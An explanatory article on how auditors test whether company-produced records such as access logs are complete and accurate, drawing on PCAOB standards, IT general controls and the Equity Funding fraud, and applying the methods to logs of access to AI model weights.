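# How auditors test whether access logs are complete and accurate, and what that means for logs of access to AI model weights

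## What an access log records and why a reviewer tests it first

An access log is a computer system's record of the requests it receives. Each entry lists who or what asked for a file, which file, the type of request, and when it was made. Security staff read these logs to find intruders, and auditors use them as evidence that a company controls its systems the way it claims to. Because the company under audit produced the log, an auditor has to establish that it leaves nothing out and that its entries are true before drawing any conclusion from it. Financial auditors have long had this problem with companies' lists of customers, invoices and equipment, and they developed ways to test them. People who examine the companies that build advanced AI systems now face the same problem.

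An AI developer might tell an outside reviewer that very few people can read the weights of its newest model, and hand over an access log to prove it. The log can't fully prove this, because it records only what people did. An unexpected name in the log would refute the claim, but if only the expected names appear, other people may still have had access and not used it. Even the narrower conclusion that nobody else read the weights holds only if the log records every read and identifies the right reader each time.

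Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs to know the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can then run the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked.

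It is plausible that few people can read the weights because, although weights are in constant use, RAND observed that most uses do not require free access to the whole file. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its own arrangement in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. A system like that can produce one record of the approvals and another of the reads, and much of what follows depends on having both.

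### One row, and the extract that reaches the reviewer

*Log format in CloudWatch Logs*, a document from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, includes a sample access record. The record contains the time of the request to the second (14:32:16 UTC on 29 April 2026), the network address it came from, the requester's identity, the operation (here a read), the name of the file and a code that identifies the request. The file in this example is a quarterly summary. If it were a model weights file, the record would belong to a weight-access log.

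The requester in that row is "DataAnalystRole", a role that several people or programs may take on, so the row alone does not identify the person behind the request. The row also has no field for a reason, so a reviewer needs other records, such as the approvals, to judge whether the read was legitimate.

The reviewer usually receives an extract of the log. An engineer at the company runs a query that selects a storage location, a span of dates and perhaps a type of request, and saves the result as a file. Each of those choices can accidentally drop rows. An engineer in California who asks in April for everything up to midnight, and forgets that the system records times in UTC, loses the last seven hours of the day. A query for reads may miss copies if the system logs copying under another name. For this reason, Singleton (2014), in *What Every IT Auditor Should Know About Computer-generated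 Reports*, advised auditors to check that a report draws on the right data file and to test its filters for dates and types of transaction. He listed access lists and logs among the reports that auditors are tempted to accept on a "leap of faith".

The log inside the system can also have gaps. AWS delivers server access log records on what it calls a best-effort basis. Most requests to a properly configured store produce a record, usually within a few hours, but AWS warns that completeness "is not guaranteed" and that the record of a particular request may arrive long afterwards or never. A read can therefore be missing from the extract because its record had not reached the log, or because the record was lost between the log and the extract. A reviewer who compares the extract with the log row by row and finds them identical has ruled out only the second kind of loss.

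### Completeness, accuracy and the population

Information produced by the entity, or IPE, is auditors' term for any report, list, log or data file that the audited organisation made and that they use as evidence. American public-company standards use "company" instead of "entity". Staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of public-company auditors, gave invoices, shipping documents and reports from the company's computer systems as examples in *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024). By the same reasoning, an extract from a log of access to model weights is IPE.

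IPE must be both complete and accurate. It is complete if it includes everything that should be recorded, and accurate if what it records about each item is true. *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) guide for auditors who work with other organisations' data, defines completeness slightly more broadly, to cover fields as well as records. Under that definition, a log that has every row is still incomplete if the requester field is blank.

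Both ideas depend on a third, the population, which is the full set of items that an auditor samples or draws a conclusion about. For the AI developer's reviewer, the population is every read of the weights during the period. The extract lists only the reads that the system recorded and an engineer passed on, so it may be incomplete. Suppose the reviewer takes forty rows from the extract, finds a valid approval for each, and reports that the developer approves access to its weights properly. If the extract leaves out the unapproved reads, that conclusion is wrong even though all forty checks were sound. The reviewer therefore tests the log before using it in any other test.

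### A log of ten rows

An invented case shows how the two kinds of fault differ. A developer claims that in one week only two employees, Osei and Marsh, read the weights of its newest model, apart from the software that runs the model for customers. The system recorded ten reads, but the developer hands over only nine rows, one with a changed name.

| Row | Time | Who read the weights | What the extract contains |
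|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 09:14 | Customer service software | Same |
| 2 | Mon 11:40 | Osei | Same |
| 3 | Tue 08:02 | Customer service software | Same |
| 4 | Tue 16:25 | Varga | **Osei** |
| 5 | Wed 08:03 | Customer service software | Same |
| 6 | Wed 13:10 | Marsh | Same |
| 7 | Thu 02:47 | Kerr | **No row** |
| 8 | Thu 08:02 | Customer service software | Same |
| 9 | Fri 10:31 | Marsh | Same |
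| 10 | Fri 15:55 | Osei | Same |

The reviewer sees nine rows, without the numbers, and nothing in them contradicts the claim. Suppose the reviewer picks three at random and compares each with a supporting record, which is a second employee's approval for an employee's read and the startup record for the software. If the Tuesday 16:25 row is among the three, the reviewer will find the alteration, because the approval for that time names Varga and the row names Osei.

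The chance of that is one in three. In general, if an extract has N rows, k of them altered, and the reviewer draws n at random, the chance of drawing at least one altered row is

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. Here that is 1 − 56/84, or one third. With all nine rows the chance is 1. Larger logs are less kind: sixty rows from an extract of 10,000 have about a 45 percent chance of including at least one of a hundred altered rows, and a 0.6 percent chance of including a single altered one. But the reviewer can always improve the odds by checking more rows, or by going straight to the odd-looking ones. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the Board's standard on audit evidence, allows for both. An auditor may test every item where a computer can do the checking, or may pick out items that look suspicious or unusual, though the results from hand-picked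 items do not carry over to the rest.

The reviewer has no chance of picking Kerr's read at 02:47 on Thursday, whether the sample is three rows or nine, because the log has no row for it. The Board's standard on sampling, PCAOB *AS 2315*, puts this among the errors that have nothing to do with sample size. Its example is receivables, the sums that customers owe a company. An auditor who writes to every customer on the list to confirm the debt will learn nothing about debts that are not on the list. Singleton made the same point about an auditor who is unsure of such a list and compensates by confirming 80 percent of the accounts. The extra letters add evidence that the listed debts are accurate, but not that the list is complete.

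### Tracing and vouching

To find items missing from a record, an auditor has to look outside it. The sampling standard's remedy is to select from a source that includes the missing items. An auditor who suspects unrecorded sales samples shipping documents and looks for the matching sales in the books. To find unrecorded bills, the auditor checks whether each payment the company made later was for a debt that should have been in the books.

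In tracing, an auditor starts with an independent source and looks for the item in the record, which tests completeness. In vouching, the auditor starts with an item in the record and looks for its support, which tests accuracy and also exposes entries for things that never happened. GAO calls both directions "tracing" but keeps their purposes separate. Auditors trace from source documents to the data if they are concerned that some records are missing, and from the data back to the documents if they are concerned that entries are wrong or ineligible.

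In the ten-row case, the reviewer can trace from the approvals to the log. Employees made six reads that week, each with an approval, so the reviewer has six approvals to look up. Four lead to a matching row. Varga's leads to a row with Osei's name on it and Kerr's leads to no row, so tracing catches both the altered row and the missing one.

A gap of this kind is a reason to ask questions but does not yet prove that the log is incomplete, because Kerr may have obtained permission and never used it. A more serious problem is that tracing from the approvals worked only because Kerr asked for approval. If Kerr had reached the weights by a route that bypassed the approval system, the read would be missing from both the approvals and the extract, and the two records would agree. The sampling standard requires a source that includes the omitted items, which can be very hard to find when somebody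 was trying not to leave a record.

The source a reviewer traces from may also be produced by the company. Shipping documents, the standard's example of such a source, appear on the PCAOB staff's list of information produced by the company (IPE), and a developer's approval records are IPE, like its access log. These records are still useful because someone who edits the log may have no access to the source, or may not think to change it, and vice versa. But the reviewer has to ask who could have changed both. Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.

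How much a missing row matters depends on the claim. A financial auditor works with a tolerable misstatement, an amount of error that the accounts can contain without misleading anybody, and one unrecorded sale usually falls well inside it. GAO likewise accepts errors in data if they would not make a reasonable person doubt the finding. The claim that only two people read the weights leaves no room for error. One missing row out of ten thousand is enough to make it false, and a thief needs to copy the weights only once.

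### Who does the testing

A financial auditor gives an opinion on a company's financial statements and, for American public companies, works under PCAOB standards. A service auditor is an accounting firm that examines the controls of a company that provides services to others, such as a cloud provider, and issues a SOC report for that company's customers and their auditors. One type, the SOC 2 Type 2 report, contains an opinion on whether security controls worked over a stated period. Anthropic is among the AI developers that have one. A customer's financial auditor may use a service auditor's report but remains responsible for judging the evidence in it, as the PCAOB staff reminded firms.

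An outside reviewer of an AI developer is anyone independent of the company who examines its records, whether or not they are an accountant. The reviewer may be a security specialist or a machine-learning researcher with no training in audit evidence, and *AS 1105* and *AS 2315* do not bind them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party examination of the leading developers, defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit gives. At the lowest level, the reviewer has a few weeks, access to the model through its API and limited non-public information. At the second, the work takes months, and the reviewer receives samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allots its computing power, and interviews with staff. If the company chooses those samples, every item in them can be genuine without the reviewer knowing what the company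 left out.

Under AS 1105, an auditor checking a report like the developer's extract may test the accuracy and completeness of the information directly, or may test the company's controls over them, including the IT general controls that govern who can enter a system and change its programs. Either way, the auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for its purpose. A log that records roles instead of individuals may be complete and accurate but still too coarse to support a claim about how many people read the weights.

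Auditors cannot always choose between the two. An access log entry has no paper original to check it against, because the system writes it at the moment of the request. In Singleton's view, internal controls become critical to any assurance about the data when no source documents exist.

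## Relying on controls over the computer, 1973 to 2009

As companies moved their books from paper to computers, auditors came to rely on controls over those computers. The risks became plain in 1973, when a fraud came to light at Equity Funding Corporation of America, a Los Angeles company that sold life insurance and mutual funds.

### The Equity Funding fraud

Equity Funding's main product combined mutual fund shares with life insurance. A customer might buy $1,000 of shares, pledge them as security for a $400 loan from the company, and use the loan to pay the first year's premium on a life insurance policy. The company's books therefore showed loans that customers owed, and the books of its insurance subsidiary showed the policies. According to the *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), officers and employees began inventing loans as early as 1964 and policies in 1969,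 presumably to keep up the price of the company's shares. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, had set up the committee to decide whether the fraud called for new auditing standards.

At the end of 1971, $1.3 billion of the $2.2 billion of life insurance on the subsidiary's books was fictitious. A year later, it was $2.1 billion out of $3.2 billion. These sums are what the policies promised to pay out, so they overstate the money involved. The committee put fictitious or inflated assets at $143.4 million by April 1973, when the company went bankrupt, including $62.3 million of loans.

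The number of false policies had to keep growing because of reinsurance, in which one insurer passes the risk on its policies to another. The reinsurers paid the subsidiary about 80 percent of the first year's premium on each policy, and from the second year on the subsidiary had to send them the full premium. Invented customers paid no premiums, so the subsidiary raised much of the money by inventing and reinsuring more policies. For example, a false policy with a $1,000 premium would bring in $800 in its first year and cost $1,000 in its second. If the subsidiary had no other source of money and no policy ever lapsed, it would need 1.25 new policies to cover that payment, then another 2.8 in the third year, when premiums would be due on 2.25 policies. The total would more than double every year.

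The computer played a smaller part in the fraud than the newspapers suggested. Staff wrote the main false entries by hand, as ordinary journal entries. In 1972 they used the computer to rebuild the subsidiary's journals, ledger and policy files for the whole year, so that the false business appeared to have arrived month by month. Clerks could have done this on paper with enormous effort. People from outside the data-processing department did much of the work, and the company allowed them to use its machines, programs and files. The committee called the whole affair "computer-assisted fraud".

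### What the auditors received when they asked for support

For the 1972 audit, the auditors needed a list of individual loans that added up to the total in the ledger. About $61 million of that total, or 61 percent, did not exist. Staff had the computer list the genuine loans repeatedly until the sum matched the ledger, so each genuine dollar appeared about two and a half times. To hide the repetition, they left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Up to a hundred loan numbers can share the same last three digits, so two lines with the same ending would not have looked wrong.

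Vouching a single line from this list would have found nothing, because a real borrower had signed a real promissory note for it. The problem was that the list repeated loans. If the auditors chose the same loan twice, staff gave them the papers of another loan with the same balance and the same last three digits, or forged some. When the auditors wrote to borrowers to confirm their debts, staff addressed the letters for the repeated loans to colleagues and friends, who had instructions on how to reply.

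Staff handled the insurance policies in a similar way. When an auditor selected a false policy, they forged the policy, the application and the medical report, or brought out the file of a real policy that had since ended. They seem to have prepared such papers only when an auditor asked. To make it appear that the subsidiary owned $24 million of bonds, they printed a list of them on a company computer and rented an office in Chicago under a name very similar to that of the bank supposedly holding them. An officer went there to intercept the auditors' letter to the bank, which did not come for several days because the auditors had forgotten to mail it.

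The fraud came to light because former employees reported it. Ray Garrett, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described the events to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr* (Garrett, 1973). A former officer of one of the group's insurance companies went to the New York insurance regulator on 7 March 1973, and a *Wall Street Journal* reporter took similar accounts from former employees to the SEC on 23 March. The subsidiary's auditors, Haskins & Sells, could not confirm the rumours. Examiners from Illinois and California, working at the company's offices, had found no bogus policies by 30 March, two days after the SEC halted trading in the shares.

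A jury convicted three men from the parent company's audit firm for their part in the fraud. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described their roles in *United States v. Weiner* (1978). One was the partner in charge of the audits from 1961 to 1973. The other two had supervised the fieldwork in turn, and one of them left in 1968 to become an officer of Equity Funding.

The AICPA committee believed that customary procedures, properly applied, would have given a reasonable degree of assurance of detecting the fraud, and it wanted no new standards for computer records. Its case is strong for the loans, because an auditor who controlled the printing of the list, with full names and loan numbers, would have seen the repetition at once. The committee added that an auditor who used the company's own programs to print the list should first test that they produced valid data.

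The committee expected customary procedures to expose the false policies as well. An auditor would trace a sample of policies to the premiums collected on them, and a sample of premiums back to the policies. This was harder for policies sold with loans, because the subsidiary and its sister company settled premiums in lump sums that an auditor could not match to particular policies. The only independent evidence of a new premium was the customer's loan on the sister company's books. Nobody had made the false policies agree with the false loans, so comparing the two sets of records would probably have exposed both. To do this, the subsidiary's auditor would have needed access to the sister company's records or help from its auditor. The committee did not investigate what the auditors had done. It also suggested that auditors should sometimes write to a sample of policyholders, which they had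 not customarily done because a company rarely has a motive to overstate what it owes.

### General controls and application controls

The AICPA had already issued a standard on computers, Statement on Auditing Standards No. 3 (SAS No. 3) of December 1974, by the time the committee reported. SAS No. 3 divided controls over computer processing into two kinds. Application controls work within one task, such as billing or payroll, and act on individual transactions. For example, a billing program might reject an invoice with no customer number. General controls cover the computer installation as a whole, including who may use it and how staff test, approve and run programs.

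An auditor can rely on an application control only while the program that contains it stays unchanged. If the auditor feeds the billing program a faulty invoice in June and the program rejects it, the test shows how the program behaved in June. Whether it would have rejected the same invoice in November depends on whether anybody altered it in between, and the evidence for that comes from general controls. A weakness in general controls therefore casts doubt on every application that runs on the machine, while a weak application control usually affects only the application that contains it.

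SAS No. 48 replaced the 1974 standard in 1984 and added computer processing to the ordinary standards on planning and evidence. In 1988, SAS No. 55 required auditors to understand internal control in every audit. According to the AICPA's guide for auditors, *Service Organizations* (2006), SAS No. 78 later revised the definition of internal control and SAS No. 94 added guidance on information technology. The PCAOB adopted the combined text for audits of public companies as *Consideration of Internal Control in a Financial Statement Audit*.

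Under that text, an auditor could still check the figures without relying on controls, but this would give much less assurance where the evidence existed only in electronic form. The text also lists what can go wrong with a computer system, including unauthorised changes to programs or data, failure to make necessary changes, and loss of data. A program applies its rules more consistently than a clerk does, but if a programmer gets a rule wrong, the program makes the same mistake on every transaction.

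### The four groups of general controls

Auditors now call these controls IT general controls, or ITGCs, and usually sort them into four groups: access to programs and data, program changes, program development and computer operations. An overdue-invoice report, a common financial report, shows what each group is for. It lists customers' unpaid bills by how late they are, and auditors use it to judge how much the company will never collect. If old debts appear new, the company looks richer than it is.

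Access controls determine who can use the invoice file and the report program. An auditor compares the list of user accounts and their permissions with the staff list and people's jobs, and checks a sample of new accounts for approval. The auditor also compares the dates people left the company with the dates their accounts were closed. If these controls fail, a sales manager might change the due date on a bill from August to November, and the program would report the false date even though it was working correctly. Equity Funding's access controls failed in this way, because people from other departments could use its computers and files. The list of accounts is also IPE, so the auditor has to establish that it is complete.

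For program changes, the auditor checks that someone requested and tested each change, and that someone other than the programmer approved it and put it into use. It is better to start from the computer's own record of changed programs and trace each change back to a request. An auditor who starts from the company's file of approved requests will find an approval every time, just as vouching rows in an access log never reveals a missing row. An unapproved change could leave out the invoices of one troublesome customer. Honest changes can also cause errors. The PCAOB text gives the example of technical staff who misunderstand how an order system processes sales and make mistakes when adapting it for a new product line.

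Program development covers new systems, whether built or bought. An auditor reads the test plans and results, checks that the people who will use the system approved it, and looks closely at the transfer of old records into it. Suppose the old system held 12,400 unpaid invoices and the new one holds 12,150 after the transfer. A report from the new system may work as designed and still omit the 250 invoices that were never transferred. Comparing counts and totals before and after the transfer would catch this, so the auditor checks that the company made the comparison and explained any difference.

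The last group, computer operations, covers running programs on time and recovering when they fail. Many companies load the day's sales into the accounts overnight. If the job fails on 31 December and nobody notices, the year-end report lacks a day of sales. The auditor inspects the schedule of jobs, picks out some that failed, and looks for evidence that an operator found the cause and ran them again. The auditor also asks who can change the schedule and whether the company has ever tried to restore its data from a backup.

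A written procedure is weak evidence for any of the four. Auditors distinguish between a control that a company has in place and one that works over time. To establish that a control works over time, they need to know how consistently staff applied it and who did so. A failure in a general control removes one reason to believe that the report is right, so the auditor needs another. It does not prove that the report is wrong, because nobody may have used the excessive access.

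### What section 404 required

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made testing controls compulsory for many auditors and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), the notice that published the Board's first standard on the subject, sets out the duties under section 404 of the Act. A public company's management had to state in its annual report whether the company's internal control over financial reporting was effective at the end of the year. The company's auditor then had to examine that assessment and report on it. These duties applied first to larger companies, for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004.

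Internal control over financial reporting means the processes that give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are reliable. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, but not certainty. A company's internal control is ineffective if it has a material weakness, currently defined as a deficiency or combination of deficiencies that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will not be prevented or caught in time.

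In 2007 the Board replaced its first standard with Auditing Standard No. 5, now PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007). Auditors now give their opinion on the controls instead of on management's assessment of them. They must test selected controls over every relevant part of the accounts, including some they would not test for an opinion on the accounts alone. They cannot infer from error-free figures that a control works, since the staff may have made no errors that year.

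The opinion on controls applies to one date, the end of the financial year. To give it, the auditor needs evidence that the controls had worked for long enough before then, which may be less than the full year. An auditor who wants to rely on a control when checking the accounts needs evidence for the whole period of reliance. A clean opinion on controls at 31 December is therefore weak evidence about a report the company ran in March.

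### Benchmarking

An automated control follows the same steps each time it runs, so testing it again every year is often unnecessary. An appendix to AS 2201 lets auditors use benchmarking instead. They test the control once to establish a baseline, and in later years may conclude that it still works without repeating the test. Auditors apply the same reasoning to the programs that produce reports.

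There are two main conditions. The general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. The auditor must also verify that the particular control has not changed since the baseline. The amount of evidence needed for this depends partly on how strong the company's controls over program changes are. The list of general controls leaves out program development, which makes sense because a replacement program would need its own baseline.

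One piece of evidence that a program is unchanged is its compilation date. Compiling translates the code that programmers write into the form that the computer runs, and the computer records when this happened. If the program in use has a compilation date before the baseline test, nobody should have compiled a new version since. However, recompiling a program without altering it gives it a new date, which raises a false alarm, and somebody with enough control over the computer may be able to set a false date. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to consider whether a report of compilation dates, which is also IPE, is available and how reliable it is.

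Benchmarking suits a control that the auditor can match to a defined program in a system that seldom changes. It suits purchased software especially well if the supplier does not let customers alter the code. But an unchanged program can still give a different answer if somebody changes the tables or settings it uses. The Board's example is a program that calculates interest from a table of rates, where an error in the table would make the interest wrong.

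The Board sets no fixed deadline for renewing the baseline. The auditor decides when to renew it by weighing the quality of the company's general controls, any changes to the relevant programs, the nature and timing of related tests, and the consequences of an error. The auditor also considers whether the business has changed in ways the program's designers did not expect.

### A report tested in year one and relied on in year three

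In an invented example, a company uses an overdue-invoice report, which the auditor tests directly in year one. The auditor checks that the report's total matches the ledger, recalculates how late forty of its invoices are, and checks whether forty unpaid invoices found through shipping records appear in it. In a copy of the system, the auditor enters bills that are 30 and 31 days late to see whether the program puts them in different groups. The tests find no errors. The auditor records the program's name, its compilation date of 14 March of the previous year, and its settings, which are the boundaries between the groups and the three sales offices whose invoices the report includes.

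In years two and three, the auditor tests the general controls, confirms that the program and its settings are the same, and relies on the baseline. In year three, the computer's record shows 42 program changes, none of them to the report. In a sample of these changes, no programmer had put their own work into use. The auditor watches an operator display the compilation date, which is still 14 March, and finds the settings unchanged. The settings still list all three of the company's sales offices, but they would have been wrong if the company had opened a fourth.

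The auditor can now rely on how the program selects and groups invoices without repeating the year-one tests of its logic. But the invoices are new, and benchmarking provides no evidence that their amounts and dates are right. The auditor still has to agree the total to the ledger and check invoices, though perhaps fewer of them, against shipping records.

In year four the company starts to record refunds as negative amounts. The report's programmer had assumed that every amount would be positive and wrote the program to skip any that weren't. One customer has three unpaid invoices of $40,000, $35,000 and $25,000 and a refund of $30,000. The ledger shows a debt of $70,000 but the report shows $100,000, even though the program and its compilation date haven't changed. The Board gives the arrival of negative amounts as an example of a change that may stop a control from working. The auditor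 has to establish a new baseline.

### People who can override the controls

Benchmarking also fails to detect changes made to the data rather than the program. A database administrator, who maintains the files that hold a company's data, can often alter a record directly, bypassing any check in the accounting system that would have blocked the change. If an administrator changes the due date on a large bill that is 120 days late, the report will be wrong even though the program is the one the auditor tested, its compilation date is genuine, and the file of program changes is in order.

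Auditors' usual answer is to segregate duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can both make a false entry and hide it. The people who write programs should not put them into use, and those who administer the database should not keep the accounts or collect from customers. Auditors test this by comparing permissions with job descriptions and looking for combinations that one person should not hold. A computer system can block a forbidden combination more reliably than a supervisor can, but computers also make a failure of segregation worse. According to the PCAOB text, the division of duties can break down when staff have, or can gain, more access than their work requires. When many people share one database, a weakness at a single point of entry may expose all of it.

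Someone must still administer the system, and two people can agree to cheat. Senior managers can also order staff to make a false entry or switch off a check, such as one that flags sales above a customer's credit limit. AS 2201 requires auditors to consider whether a company has controls that address override by management, such as reviews of unusual journal entries and oversight by the audit committee, the board members who supervise the accounts. The PCAOB accepts that these controls can reduce the risk but not eliminate it. At Equity Funding, officers directed the fraud and employees helped them, so under a rule requiring two people to approve each entry, the second approver would also have been involved.

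Companies also record what their administrators do, but the record is useful only if the administrators cannot edit it. Auditors later began to audit controls over logging separately. The record can also be incomplete, and omissions can be hard to find. The AICPA committee observed that to be sure of finding one concealed debt, auditors would have to write to practically every possible creditor.

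An auditor who finds that one person can change both the program and the data cannot rely on benchmarking, because the baseline from an earlier year is no longer evidence about this year's report. The auditor has to test the report itself.

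## Testing a company's own reports directly, 2010 to 2024

Since 2010, auditors have had to test the accuracy and completeness of a company's report, or the controls over them. The PCAOB adopted this requirement as one paragraph of Auditing Standard No. 15, now AS 1105, which also requires the information to be precise enough for the audit.

Whether an auditor tests a report directly or tests the controls over it depends largely on how often the company runs the report. One set of control tests can cover every copy of a weekly report, while a direct test is evidence only about the copies the auditor examined. But a direct test still works if the controls are weak or untested. According to *IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)*, guidance from the accounting firm BDO, the strength of the controls often determines how much direct testing an auditor needs.

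The auditor must always check that a report is precise enough for the test. A sales report that gives only monthly totals may be complete and accurate, but it can't show whether the company recorded a 2 January sale in December. For that, the auditor needs a report that lists each sale with its date.

Under AS 1105, auditors cannot conclude that a control works based only on what the company's staff tell them. An accountant may believe that a list is complete and still be wrong, perhaps because a former colleague wrote the query that produces it.

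### Controls that depend on a report

Many controls consist of a person reading a report. Suppose a credit manager reviews the list of overdue invoices every month, chases the worst debts and signs the list. If the list leaves out one sales office, the manager can review it carefully all year and never learn about that office's debts. An auditor who checks only for the twelve signatures might wrongly conclude that the control works.

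The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) states that when a control uses a report from a computer system, the control's effectiveness depends partly on the controls over that report's accuracy and completeness. The auditor therefore has to test both the control that uses the report and the controls over the report. The staff added that a signature on a review is by itself little or no evidence that the review is effective.

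The worked example is a company with four branches. Each month the financial controller of every branch compares its expenses with last year's and with the forecast, and investigates any difference above a limit the chief financial officer set. To test this control, the auditor obtains the information that a controller used, repeats the comparison and checks whether the same differences stand out. The auditor also considers whether the limit is low enough to expose an error that matters. The figures and forecasts come from a single, centrally managed system whose controls the auditor has already tested.

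Inspectors had found that some firms had not tested the logic of the queries that extracted data for the reports. Others had discovered weak IT general controls but had done no further work on the reports that relied on them. In some audits, the firm had tested the general controls, but they did not cover a customised query used by the control it wanted to rely on. For example, an accountant may write a query in a spreadsheet tool on a laptop, where the company's strict procedure for changing accounting programs does not apply, so testing that procedure gives the auditor no evidence about the query.

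The staff wrote the alert after three years of poor inspection results. In a report on the 2010 inspections of eight large firms, they had found that 46 of 309 audits, or 15 percent, lacked enough evidence for the firm's opinion on internal control. In 39 of those 46 audits, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. The overlap is unsurprising because auditors who rely on controls do less checking of the accounts themselves. These figures include every kind of failing in the audit of controls, not only untested reports. *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*, a reminder from the Center for Audit Quality to its member audit firms, repeated the instruction to test both the control and the controls over the report.

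### Four places where a report can go wrong

PCAOB staff later illustrated the need for completeness with a list of additions, which are the equipment and other long-term assets a company acquired during the year. They warned that an auditor who does not test whether the list is complete may miss fictitious additions as well as errors. The warning about fictitious additions seems odd at first, because a completeness test is meant to find items missing from the list, not items that do not exist.

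In an invented example, a haulage company's ledger records $20 million of additions, including $1.5 million for a crane that the company never bought. The company gives the auditor a list of 400 genuine additions that total $18.5 million. The auditor could vouch every line to a supplier's invoice and find nothing wrong. The fake crane purchase is missing from the list, and the auditor would notice the $1.5 million gap only by comparing the list's total with the ledger.

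Errors could enter the haulier's list through the source data, the extraction, the query's logic and parameters, or editing after export. A test that catches one of these kinds of error often misses another.

The source data are the records from which the computer draws the list. Suppose a clerk records the purchase of a $60,000 trailer as a repair. The trailer is then missing from the equipment register, the ledger account for equipment and the list, so comparing the three will not reveal the error. To find it, the auditor has to start from evidence outside the register. The auditor might choose large payments to suppliers, see what they bought and look for it in the list, or note the numbers on some trailers in the company's yard and look for those. To test accuracy, the auditor checks lines in the list against the invoices and the vehicles.

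Singleton recommended comparing a report with information from outside the computer system as the best assurance. His example was a business that bills at a standard rate, so its operating records can be used to check its billing. If the haulier charges $1.50 a kilometre and its drivers' logbooks show 8 million chargeable kilometres, its billing report should total about $12 million. A total of $10.5 million would need an explanation. This comparison can reveal a gap in the total but can't identify the missing bills. The logbooks would also be less useful if the billing department kept them, because they would be less independent of the report.

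The extraction moves the chosen rows from the system into a file. An export can stop halfway, or draw on a test copy of the database instead of the live one. Many companies also copy their records into a data warehouse, a separate database for reporting, and a nightly copy may partly fail without anyone following up. Auditors usually test the extraction by taking a figure from the system, called a control total, and comparing it with the same figure in the file. Armanino's *What’s Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)* (2021), another accounting firm's guide, recommends comparing dollar totals or hash totals, with line counts as the second choice.

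A hash total is the sum of a field that nobody would otherwise add up, such as asset numbers. Suppose the system holds assets 101, 102, 103 and 104, which add up to 410. If the export loses 103 and repeats 101, the file still has four lines, but the total is 408. A file that held 101 and 104 twice each would also total 410, which is unlikely to happen by accident but which a fraudster can arrange. Equity Funding's staff repeated genuine loans until their list agreed with the ledger, so an auditor should also search the file for repeated items, using the full identifying numbers.

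The auditor can also watch the extraction. The accountant signs in to the live system and runs the query, and the auditor notes the row count on screen before the accountant saves the file. Under AS 1105, observation is evidence only about the moment it takes place, and people may work differently when they know an auditor is watching. Observation therefore suits a single extraction on which the auditor will rely, but it is weaker evidence that the company extracted its other reports in the same way.

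The query is the instruction that selects the rows. Its logic is fixed, but somebody chooses its parameters, such as the dates, at each run. If the haulier's query selected only equipment with the status "in use", it would leave out a van that the company bought in March and wrote off in October, even though the van was an addition. A wrong parameter can also cause omissions. If the accountant entered 2 January as the start of the year, the query would leave out anything bought on 1 January.

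An auditor can test the query by comparing each condition with the purpose of the list. The auditor can also choose items that a badly written condition would leave out, such as purchases on the first and last days of the year and equipment the company has since sold, and look for them in the list.

Running the company's query again is a weak test of its logic. If the auditor gets the same 400 lines, the original export probably lost nothing and nobody changed the file afterwards, but the query would leave out the van both times. To test the rule, the auditor has to write a separate query or reproduce the result from the underlying records. For the haulier, comparing the list with the ledger would also expose the missing van, because the ledger total includes its cost. A list of user accounts has no amounts to add up and no ledger to check them against, so the auditor depends much more on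 understanding the query.

Once the file has left the system, anyone who has it can edit it. BDO's list of common problems includes Excel files that people have filtered, edited or overwritten without leaving a trace. People can also lose data by accident. An Excel worksheet holds at most 1,048,576 rows, so a person who opens a file of 1.2 million rows in Excel and saves it loses about 150,000 of them. Armanino considers PDF the format least prone to manipulation, but auditors cannot easily run calculations on a PDF, and most companies export to Excel.

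The simplest protection is for the auditor to take the file as soon as it is exported, before anyone else can open it. Otherwise, the auditor compares the file with a fresh export. Counts and totals will usually reveal a deleted row, but a changed name, like the one in the ten-row access log, changes neither. To find it, the auditor has to compare the two files row by row. Some differences will be legitimate, since staff may have entered late invoices between the two exports, and the auditor has to check the explanation for each one.

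When a test reveals a difference, AS 1105 requires the auditor to do whatever is necessary to resolve it and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit. The haulier might explain that it ran the list before recording its last batch of purchases. The auditor then asks for that batch and finds either invoices for $1.5 million of equipment or a crane with no invoice. In Singleton's view, a company's own reconciliation of two records is useful evidence only if staff have researched, explained and resolved the differences promptly. If the auditor still cannot establish that a report is reliable, they may be able to answer the same question from another source. For example, they can check whether payments arrived after the end of the year instead of writing to the customers on a doubtful list.

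### Standard, custom and one-off reports

Reports differ in how many people have tested them before the auditor arrives. Armanino divides them into three kinds. It rates standard reports, which come with purchased accounting software, as the lowest risk. The supplier wrote them for many customers, and the company's staff can change them little or not at all. Custom reports carry medium risk. The company's IT department writes them when no standard report meets the need, but the staff who requested them know roughly what to expect, and the company tests and approves them before use.

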